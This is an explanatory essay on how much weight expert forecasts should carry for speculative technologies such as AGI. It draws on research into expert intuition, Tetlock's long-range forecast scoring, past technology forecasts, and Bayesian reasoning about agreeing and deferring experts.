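# How Much Expert Opinion Should Count in Forecasts of Speculative Technologies

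## Speculative technological forecasts and the people who make them

A speculative technological forecast is a prediction about a technology that does not yet exist, has no close precedent, and offers no early way to check the prediction. The best-known current examples concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Governments, investors and ordinary people have to decide what to do about such forecasts long before anyone can tell whether they are right. Most cannot work out the answer for themselves, so they rely on people who seem to know. Survey researchers, psychologists who study prediction, and philosophers have taken up the question of how much those people's opinions should count as evidence, as have critics who liken the belief in coming superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly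 every cognitive task) to a religion.

Eminent people's forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are hard to use in practice because their dates differ widely. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but the company made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's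 Soon'*.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work in AI, thinks that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are a dead end. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he had left Meta to build a different kind of system at his own company, AMI. In October 2024, he said that "human-level AI" would take "several years if not a decade", but that it could take much longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, describes sceptics who expect present methods to hit fundamental limits and AGI to arrive in the 2050s or later. The review also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by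 2047.

These people are partly answering different questions. A system that could do most economically valuable work but failed at some task a person finds easy would meet Brockman's definition of AGI but not the survey's. Definitions explain only part of the spread, however. Sarma and colleagues observe that even when the definition is fixed, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

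### Why these forecasts are hard to test

The most obvious obstacle to judging these forecasters is how far ahead they forecast. Readers can learn almost nothing about a forecaster's skill from a forecast for 2047 until the 2040s, and by then the forecaster may have replaced it several times. Hassabis told an interviewer in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years off, which meant roughly 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or a little sooner, and his latest estimate is 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. It is reasonable to revise a forecast as evidence comes in, but the revisions leave it unclear which of the three statements anyone should hold him to.

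Speculative technologies also lack close precedents. Forecasters can't estimate when AGI will arrive from past cases, as they can with next month's rainfall, so they use analogies such as the electric motor, the internet or the Industrial Revolution. Their forecasts depend heavily on which analogy they choose.

Vague terms also let people disagree about whether a forecast came true even after its date has passed. This has already happened with AGI, which Brockman himself called a "gray, fuzzy thing". Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds the first view. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced AGI's arrival in a 2023 essay, arguing that the language models of the time could do things nobody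 had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked under the banner of AGI before companies took it up, disagrees, saying that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet first. More facts about the models might not settle this, because the two men mean different things by the word.

Test scores do not remove the problem. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, where it could not. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said that the result did not prove AGI, because the environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes outside researchers who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy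 optimisation rather than general intelligence.

A forecaster can avoid vagueness by writing down exactly what would count as the prediction coming true, as forecasting platforms such as Metaculus do. But Sarma and colleagues note that a checkable criterion is nearly always narrower than the idea it stands for and so easier to meet, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier.

Forecasts differ in how badly they suffer from each of these problems, as three examples show.

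| Forecast | Wait for an answer | Precedents | Clarity of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price of solar panels next year | About a year | Many years of prices for much the same product | High, once the forecaster names a type of panel and a market |
| Fusion power by a stated year | Often a decade or more | Partial: other reactors, other first-of-a-kind machines | Middling: "fusion power" could mean a reaction that yields net energy, a plant that feeds the grid, or a plant that makes a profit |
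| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Up to 74 years | None | "Extinction" is clear, "from AI" much less so |

The solar forecast is hardly speculative, while the extinction forecast is highly speculative. Fusion falls in between, partly because outsiders can check the milestones engineers pass along the way. The extinction forecast does have a clear outcome, since "everyone is dead" is a much sharper condition than "AGI has arrived", but the cause is unclear. If people used an AI system to design a pathogen and released it themselves, forecasters would have to decide whether that counts.

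It also differs from the other two in that nobody would be left to score it if it came true. Survival to 2100 would only slightly favour a person who put the risk at 5 percent over one who put it at 20 percent, because they gave survival a 95 percent and an 80 percent chance respectively.

### Some terms for weighing a forecast

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. If someone thinks AGI by 2030 is about as likely as drawing a heart from a shuffled pack of cards, their credence in it is about 25 percent.

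*Deference* means moving one's credence toward another person's because that person holds it, not because of their arguments. If our card-drawer hears Hassabis's estimate but none of his reasons and goes from 25 to 40 percent, she has deferred to him. If she moves because he points to recent progress in AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and she finds that persuasive, she has responded to an argument. Most real changes of mind probably mix the two, and it can be hard for people to tell how much each contributed to their own.

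*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. Measuring calibration requires many settled forecasts. There are none about the arrival of AGI that all sides accept, so nobody can yet demonstrate calibration on that question.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone compares a new case to, and a *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that set. For a planned fusion plant, the reference class might be every first-of-a-kind power station. If 12 out of 40 such stations had opened by their promised year (the numbers are invented), the base rate for opening on time would be 30 percent. A critic could object that the right class is earlier fusion projects, and might get a very different figure. People have little room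 to disagree about the right class for solar prices, but a great deal for AGI.

### Four kinds of expert

A domain expert is someone who knows the subject of a forecast deeply, whether or not they forecast well. In debates about AI, "expert" is used for at least four groups of people, who know different things.

Those who build the technology, like Brockman, Hassabis and LeCun, can claim to know what present systems do, which obstacles have recently fallen, and what their own laboratories will try next, some of which no one else can know. Sarma and colleagues say that companies hold the most informative data on how much AI now speeds up AI research, such as internal productivity figures. The builders also have interests. The firms with the largest investments often announce the shortest timelines, and Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments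 and the public take the subject more seriously. LeCun's doubts about language models also fit the interests of his company, which is building an alternative. These interests don't show that any of them is wrong, but they are a reason not to treat their statements as disinterested readings of private data.

People who work closely with a technology can misjudge even its present effects. In a 2025 randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they used the AI tools of the day, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have since changed a great deal, but the gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times is a reason for caution about insiders' impressions, whether favourable or unfavourable.

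People who study the risks can claim to know how a capable system might cause harm, which safeguards exist and where those fail. Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, now belongs to this group as well as to the builders. He helps lead LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to develop AI that is safe by design. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he admits that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier, and that he had concentrated on the good side of his work. He was one of the people who understood the technology best, yet by his own account he was slow to see where it might lead. People who think the danger is negligible seldom make a career of studying it, so the average opinion among risk researchers probably leans toward concern for that reason alone.

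Generalist forecasters claim skill at turning scattered evidence into probabilities rather than technical knowledge, and some can prove they have that skill. Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers selected for accuracy on many short-range questions with scored answers. It is uncertain whether their skill carries over to a question like when AGI will arrive, where the date is distant and the definition is contested. Sarma and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical basis for weighting superforecasters' forecasting skill against AI researchers' subject knowledge.

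Scholars of past technologies, mostly historians and economists, know how earlier inventions spread and how long they took to matter. Productivity gains across American manufacturing, for example, came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. This history is useful to forecasters because it shows that a working machine can take decades to transform an economy. But the same delay may not apply to software, which needs no rewiring of factory floors, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Historians of electrification also have no special insight into whether a given neural network design can learn to plan.

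### Possibility, timing and consequences

Much confusion about who is an authority comes from treating three questions as one: whether a technology is possible, when it will arrive, and what effects it will have.

LeCun is a good test case because he rejects one route to AGI without denying that AGI is possible. He calls that route a "dead end", but when he spoke in 2024 of "several years if not a decade", he assumed that another exists. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Bengio agrees with him that intelligent machines are achievable but disagrees sharply about the consequences, and wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. The two men, whom the press often groups with Geoffrey Hinton as the "godfathers" of AI, have comparable standing in the science of neural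 networks. That standing bears most directly on whether a method can work, and much less on whether societies would keep control of the result, which also depends on politics, commerce and the behaviour of systems that nobody has built.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that a forecast might date: when a capability first exists, probably inside one company; when products and workplaces use it widely; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. AI researchers tend to forecast the first and economists the last. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

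A single headline probability conceals all of this. For extinction caused by AGI before 2100, the three questions combine as follows:

P(extinction from AGI by 2100) = P(AGI is possible) × P(AGI arrives by 2100, if possible) × P(extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by then)

Suppose one person assigns 90, 80 and 5 percent to the three factors, and another assigns 40, 30 and 30 percent. Both products are 3.6 percent. A survey that asked only for the final number would show perfect agreement, even though the first person thinks AGI is likely and fairly safe and the second thinks it is unlikely and very dangerous. A reader who wanted to defer to them would do better to ask for each factor separately, since the person worth listening to on the first may have no special insight into the third. Even the full product leaves out the serious damage that an AI system well short of AGI could do, for instance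 in biology or cybersecurity.

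## When work in a field gives skill at forecasting it

A person can know a subject thoroughly and still be bad at predicting it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the example of financial analysts, who may judge well whether a company will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Other investors have the same knowledge of the company and have already traded on it, so it no longer helps anyone predict the price.

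An AI researcher may know exactly why a model fails at some task without knowing how long a fix will take. The timing depends on ideas nobody has had yet, how much money investors supply, and what governments allow. A career in machine learning teaches little about investors or governments.

Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm among professionals. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors can be good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe a firm, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. It is therefore more useful to ask which predictions AI researchers have had a chance to get good at than whether they are experts.

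### Regularity and feedback

The two psychologists came to the question with opposite experiences. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Klein had studied the commanders of fire crews, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if it seemed likely to work, generally with success.

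Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree, but they agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust only if two conditions are met. The environment must be regular, with stable links between signs a person could notice and what happens afterwards. The person must also have had a chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses who care for very sick newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked them about particular cases, they learned that the nurses were using some signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

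Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and his hunches kept coming true because he did not wash his hands and was giving patients the disease.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often comes from how consistent a person's information is, and that flimsy information can be very consistent. Someone with a detailed and consistent story about AI in 2035 will probably feel surer of it than the evidence warrants.

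These conditions apply to intuitive judgments, which come to mind without conscious reasoning. A forecaster who builds an explicit model, with inputs that others can inspect, relies less on intuition. But the forecaster still has to choose the model and decide what counts as AGI in it, and nobody has had useful feedback on those choices either.

### Which tasks suit experts

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why some researchers had found experts to be poor judges while others had found them excellent. He noticed that the researchers who found poor judgment had mostly studied experts on behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found skill had studied experts on things that stay constant, such as physicists.

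His list of professions that perform well included astronomers, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, and judges of soil and livestock. His list of those that perform poorly included stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Physicians, nurses and auditors were on both lists because they do some tasks well and others badly.

According to Shanteau, experts tend to do well when they judge things rather than behaviour, when those things change little, and when the same task comes up again and again with feedback each time. It also helps if the problem is fairly predictable and splits into parts, if experts agree about what they are looking at, and if they have objective methods and decision aids. A rough application of some of these features to four tasks looks like this:

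| Feature | Tomorrow's rain | A chess move | Political change over decades | The date of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the expert judges | A changing system that obeys known physics | A fixed board with fixed rules | People and governments that react to one another | Researchers, firms and governments that react to one another |
| Repetition | Daily | Thousands of games | Rare, and each case differs | At most once |
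| Feedback | The next day | Within the game | After years or decades | None that all sides accept |
| Agreement about what they are looking at | High | High | Often low | Low, starting with the definition |
| Decision aids | Computer models of the atmosphere | Chess programs | Base rates, for some questions | Trend models with a disputed link to AGI |

Chess offers nearly ideal conditions for developing skill through practice. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs some 10,000 hours to acquire the skill, and every game ends in a clear result. But playing chess gives even a grandmaster no practice at predicting which country will produce the world champion in 2050.

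Frequent feedback builds forecasting skill only if the events being forecast follow regular patterns. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that experience can supply accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. A roulette player sees a result every minute, but those results don't help predict the next spin.

AGI timing ranks worst in the table, but AI researchers do get quick feedback on smaller questions. They train a model, test it, and soon see whether a method worked, which should make them decent judges of what will improve the next model. Kahneman thinks this kind of experience breeds overconfidence. Professionals gain confidence from prompt feedback on their short-term judgments, while feedback on their long-term judgments is late and ambiguous, if it comes at all. A researcher who has correctly predicted several model releases may be more confident about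 2040 than those successes justify.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock carried out the best-known test of expert prediction, which he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Between 1984 and 2003 he collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists. They gave probabilities for outcomes such as changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, mostly one, three or five years ahead. The questions covered topics both inside and outside their specialities. Tetlock compared their accuracy with that of simple rules, such as always giving the base rate.

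The specialists struggled to beat people from other fields or the simple rules. Kahneman and Klein took this as evidence that the environment was at fault, not the experts. They pointed out that the twentieth century would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and concluded that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible".

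Tetlock's data cannot support a conclusion that strong. His main study reached only five years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* that it contained no evidence about whether longer forecasts are futile. They also reject the popular summary that experts did no better than chimps throwing darts. The experts' accuracy fell as events became more distant, but how fast it fell depended on the region, the period and the kind of outcome.

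### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock had also collected much longer-range forecasts, which he and his colleagues were able to score by 2022. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 possible secessions and border changes over the same periods. The researchers used the forecasters' descriptions of their own work to classify four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group as experts on borders.

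The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 90 percent to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. These were the average scores for the 25-year forecasts:

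| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the topic | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Always give the base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Always predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The proliferation experts beat the base-rate rule even though the researchers based the rule on the true frequency of change over the following 25 years, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

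The experts did so by better distinguishing the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years from those that did not. On average, they gave the first group a 72 percent chance and the second 9 percent, while the other forecasters gave 52 and 13 percent. Across all three time spans, when an expert put the chance above 50 percent, the event failed to happen 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others, so the experts were not simply more alarmed. Border specialists had no such advantage. For border changes that happened within 25 years, they gave an average chance of 37 percent, slightly less than the 41 percent from non-specialists.

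So knowledge of a field can improve forecasts over 25 years, and "simply impossible" was too strong. The evidence is thin, however. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the hundreds of separate probabilities that forecasters gave for them are evidence about only three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that they asked easy questions in a calm period.

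The difference between the two topics probably comes from how visible the causes were. A government that wants a bomb needs years of work and large facilities, which specialists know how to look for. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested the next year, and North Korea in 2006. Secessions depend more on wars and sudden shifts in popular feeling.

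AGI is like nuclear proliferation in that companies trying to build it need data centres and chips that outsiders can count. But people who forecast AGI do not know what it takes to build it, whereas by 1997 proliferation forecasters knew that nuclear weapons worked and roughly what it took to make one. Their main uncertainty was which governments would go ahead.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat. Proliferation experts put it at 5 percent within ten years, and the others at 13 percent. No such attack took place, so the experts scored better. If one had taken place before 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). Over 100 years the two groups' estimates barely differed, at 40 and 42 percent. Anyone who gives a catastrophe a low probability will score well until it happens, so even decades of good scores on such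 a question are weak evidence of skill.

### Old forecasts of new technologies

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. The book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, according to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. A panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely (Albright 2002, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*), which is poor calibration for innovations that the book called very likely.

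The share of forecasts that the panel judged right varied widely by field. It was about 80 percent in computers and communication and lower in the other eight fields. Many of the computing items on the 1967 list needed only cheaper or better versions of existing machines, so it would be a mistake to treat AGI as another computing forecast with an 80 percent chance of being right.

The list also makes excessive optimism easier to see than omissions. Kahn and Wiener named inventions they expected, so an invention that never arrived counted against them, but one they had failed to imagine did not.

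Scoring old forecasts takes a lot of judgment. Coefficient Giving quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion, so whether the forecast was right depends on how much error the scorer allows. The organisation, under its earlier name Open Philanthropy, noted that many old forecasts are too imprecise to check, and that the necessary data may be secret, unreliable or no longer available.

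Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter periods and when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods. However, a larger number of the events that experts predicted eventually took place. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

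For AI, this conclusion would mean trusting researchers on whether AGI is possible while discounting their dates. But experts may have a better record only because they predicted safer things. If one person predicts a slightly better battery and another predicts a cure for ageing, the first will probably have the better record even if they are no better at forecasting. To separate skill from caution, we would need experts and non-experts to answer the same questions.

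Work on the costs of energy technologies comes closer to this. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested specialists' earlier probabilistic cost forecasts for six technologies, along with forecasts from statistical models, against actual costs in 2019. The models projected costs from past trends, either over time or as production grew. Their ranges contained the true cost much more often than the specialists' did, and their middle estimates were closer to it. Both methods underestimated how fast costs would fall for almost every technology.

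A similar pattern holds well beyond technology. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between human judgment and mechanical formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63, the humans did better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. One reason is that people, unlike formulas, often give different answers when they get the same facts.

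A simple forecasting model needs a set of similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that stay much the same. Solar costs meet all three requirements, at least for a while. The success of simple models in energy is a reason to distrust experts' dates for AGI, but AGI has no earlier cases, so these models aren't a proven alternative.

These records also do not support applying a standard correction to expert forecasts. Kahn and Wiener were too optimistic, the energy specialists were too pessimistic, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too early as too late. Someone who adds ten years to every expert forecast of AGI, on the grounds that experts are always too optimistic, assumes a bias that the wider record does not show.

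### Rutherford's moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, was annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron striking one atom releases two more neutrons, each of which can strike another atom, so that the process spreads. He applied for a patent in 1934. Other scientists discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms split, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

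People who want others to take AI seriously often tell this story. It shows that a scientist of the highest rank can make a badly wrong forecast about his own field shortly before events disprove it. It is almost no evidence of how often that happens, since people remember the speech only because Rutherford was wrong. In 1989 most physicists quickly dismissed two chemists' claim to have achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. The physicists have been right so far, but hardly anyone cites this as an example of expert foresight. If eminent scientists had dismissed 100 proposed technologies and been right about 95 (the numbers are invented), the five mistakes would still provide enough embarrassing quotations to fill a page.

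The same selection effect applies to Szilard's story. Plenty of scientists have been irritated by a famous colleague's pessimism and set out to prove him wrong, and most of those who failed have been forgotten. In 1933, Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. His story is also a bad argument for trusting outsiders over experts, since he was a physicist too. Anyone who consulted experts in 1933 would have had to choose between them without knowing who would turn out to be right.

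### Whether AI researchers have a trend to follow

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and also considered whether such experts can foresee progress in AI. They cited Tetlock's research on political experts as a reason for doubt, and accepted that AI might look even harder to predict because it depends on scientific breakthroughs. But they argued that long-run progress can be regular even when individual breakthroughs are not, as in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy. They said that AI performance in games, computer vision and a standard type of logic problem had followed similar trends, which AI experts could use in their predictions.

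They also noted that an average of many predictions usually beats one from a randomly chosen person. Tetlock and colleagues found the same, with the largest benefit for forecasts 25 years ahead. But averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, so it would have done little for the energy specialists, who mostly erred in the same direction.

A steady trend can make a forecaster's ignorance less costly. Suppose that some measure of AI progress doubles every year, and that AGI requires R times today's level. The wait is then:

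years until AGI = log₂ R

If one expert thinks R is a thousand times larger than another does, their dates differ by only about ten years, because ten yearly doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. Experts could therefore be very wrong about what AGI requires and still make useful forecasts of when it will come. If each doubling took three years, the same disagreement would put their dates about thirty years apart.

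Extrapolating a trend works only if the trend continues and the measure is the right one. Solar forecasts predict dollars per watt, which is what buyers care about. No AI test has an agreed score that marks the arrival of AGI, and LeCun would say that the trend lines of language models do not lead to AGI at all. Grace and colleagues also chose their examples from fields where progress had been regular, unlike coal, which has shown no comparable long-run fall in price.

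Anyone can extrapolate a trend, so AI researchers' forecasts deserve more weight than the extrapolation only if the researchers can tell when the trend is about to change. They have had few chances to practise this.

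## How far an expert's statement should change a reader's mind

Even a forecaster whose skill is unproven can provide some evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AGI will arrive by 2035, and then hears an AI researcher call it "likely". How much she should change her estimate depends on how much more likely the researcher would be to say this if AGI were coming by 2035 than if it weren't.

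Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns that comparison into a number. The rule is simplest when chances are written as odds. For example, a 10 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds before she hears the researcher, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose the researcher would say "likely" with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false (all the numbers here are invented). The ratio is 2, so prior odds of 1 to 9 (a probability of 10 percent) become posterior odds of 2 to 9 (about 18 percent).

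Out of 1,000 claims like this one, about 100 are true. The researcher calls 60 of the true claims likely, but also 270 of the 900 false ones. Only 60 of the 330 claims that the researcher calls likely are true, so the researcher's statement raises the probability that a claim is true from about 10% to about 18%.

The second probability, 0.3, is easy to forget but matters a lot. If the researcher would call a false claim likely only 3 percent of the time, the same statement would raise the reader's estimate to 69 percent. If the figure were 55 percent, her estimate would reach only 11 percent, because enthusiasm about AGI from someone who is enthusiastic about nearly everything is almost no evidence. If she asks the researcher and he declines to say "likely", she should lower her estimate from 10 percent to 6.

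Nobody has measured these probabilities for AGI forecasters, so a reader has to guess them from what she knows about the speaker. An executive who is raising money to build AGI would probably say it is near whether or not it is, so the ratio is close to 1. If the same executive said AGI was decades away, that would be much stronger evidence.

### Ten experts who agree

Suppose that ten researchers say "likely", each with the same two probabilities. If they are independent, each one doubles the odds. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, which takes the reader from 10 percent to 99 percent. If nine of the researchers are repeating the first, she should stay at the 18 percent she reached after hearing the first.

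Two forecasters are "independent" here if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one of them said tells us nothing more about what the other will say, so their mistakes must not tend to coincide. Independent forecasters can still agree often, because good forecasters are often right. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer correctly five times out of six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met.

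Most real groups fall somewhere between full independence and pure repetition. One common way to handle them is to work out how many independent experts the group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of experts is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Raising the likelihood ratio, 2, to the power of 1.8 gives about 3.5, which brings the reader's probability to 28 percent.

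| Correlation between errors | Ten experts count as | Reader's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 18% |

Adding experts doesn't help much when their errors are strongly correlated. As the group grows, the effective number of independent experts approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, a group of any size is worth at most two independent experts. A thousand such experts would raise the reader's probability to 31 percent, compared with 47 percent for three independent experts.

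The formula rests on strong assumptions. Each expert's signal is the truth plus a normally distributed error, with the same variance σ² for every expert and the same correlation r between every pair. The average of n such errors has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, the same as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent errors. The formula also assumes that every "likely" is an equally strong signal.

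The answer changes if the experts depend on each other in a different way. Suppose that half the time all ten repeat a single source, and half the time each judges separately. The correlation between any two is again 0.5. But ten experts judging separately would all say "likely" less than 1 percent of the time even if the claim were true, so when all ten do, they have almost certainly repeated the source. The reader should then stay at about 18 percent rather than move to 28 percent.

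### Followers and the people they follow

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) contains the best-known philosophical argument against counting experts. Goldman lists the number of agreeing experts among five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival authorities, but he also describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Counting those followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, just as a rumour is no better confirmed when a fourth person repeats it.

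He proves the point with Bayes' rule. Once a reader knows what the leader said, a follower's agreement multiplies her odds by this ratio:

P(follower agrees, if the leader says it and it is true) / P(follower agrees, if the leader says it and it is false)

A blind follower agrees with the leader whether the leader is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't move. The same is true of someone who agrees 80 percent of the time in either case. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A follower who agrees 90 percent of the time when the leader is right and 60 percent when the leader is wrong has a ratio of 1.5, so their agreement would raise our reader's probability from 18 to 25 percent.

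A second expert can add evidence by reaching the same conclusion through a separate route, such as a different experiment, or by listening to the first expert's reasons, looking for objections the first had not considered, and finding that they fail. A small group that does this may be better evidence than a large one that doesn't.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with the example of people who repeat a meteorologist's forecasts. These people may be hopeless at predicting the weather but still be good judges of meteorologists. If sensible people who know her record choose to rely on her, their choice is a reason to trust her.

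Coady is right about such people, but Goldman's ratio can accommodate them. Suppose that half of all researchers are good, and say "likely" with probability 0.7 when a claim is true and 0.1 when it is false. The other half toss a coin. The reader can't tell the two kinds apart, so she uses the averages, which are 0.6 and 0.3, as before. Suppose also that a follower can partly tell them apart, and repeats good researchers 90 percent of the time and coin-tossers 30 percent of the time. A researcher who calls a claim likely is more likely to be a good one if the claim is true than if it is false, so the follower repeats true claims more often than false ones without thinking about AGI herself. The follower's agreement raises the reader's probability from 18 to 27 percent.

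Followers can at most convince the reader that the researcher is one of the good ones, which would raise the reader's estimate to 44 percent. Ten followers who had each checked the researcher separately would be enough to do that, whereas ten independent researchers would raise her estimate to 99 percent.

Coady concedes that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, and draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people state their views one after another. Once the first few agree, the next person may reasonably decide that their combined judgment outweighs her own evidence, and join them. Everyone after her reasonably does the same, so only the first few statements contain any information about the question.

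In a 2013 paper, Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady. She argued that a second expert's belief can add support even if it depends completely on the first expert's, provided the second used their own judgment in relying on the first. That means considering whether the source is reliable and watching for reasons to doubt it. Someone who repeats a source without this judgment isn't forming beliefs rationally, so Lackey would not count that person as the expert's equal.

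She thought the case for counting partly dependent experts was even stronger. Alves and Posselt give the example of two specialists who believe a claim because they read it in the same new book. Each used their own training to judge the book, so a novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than a novice who hears from one. This seems right, although the second specialist adds less than an independent one would, because errors in the book's data may mislead both.

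Barnett accepts most of Lackey's examples but rejects her conclusion. If a reader already knows that the second expert checked the source and approved of it, she learns nothing more from that expert's agreement, because the approval was the evidence. As a test for all these cases, he proposes asking how confidently someone could have predicted that the second person would agree with the first.

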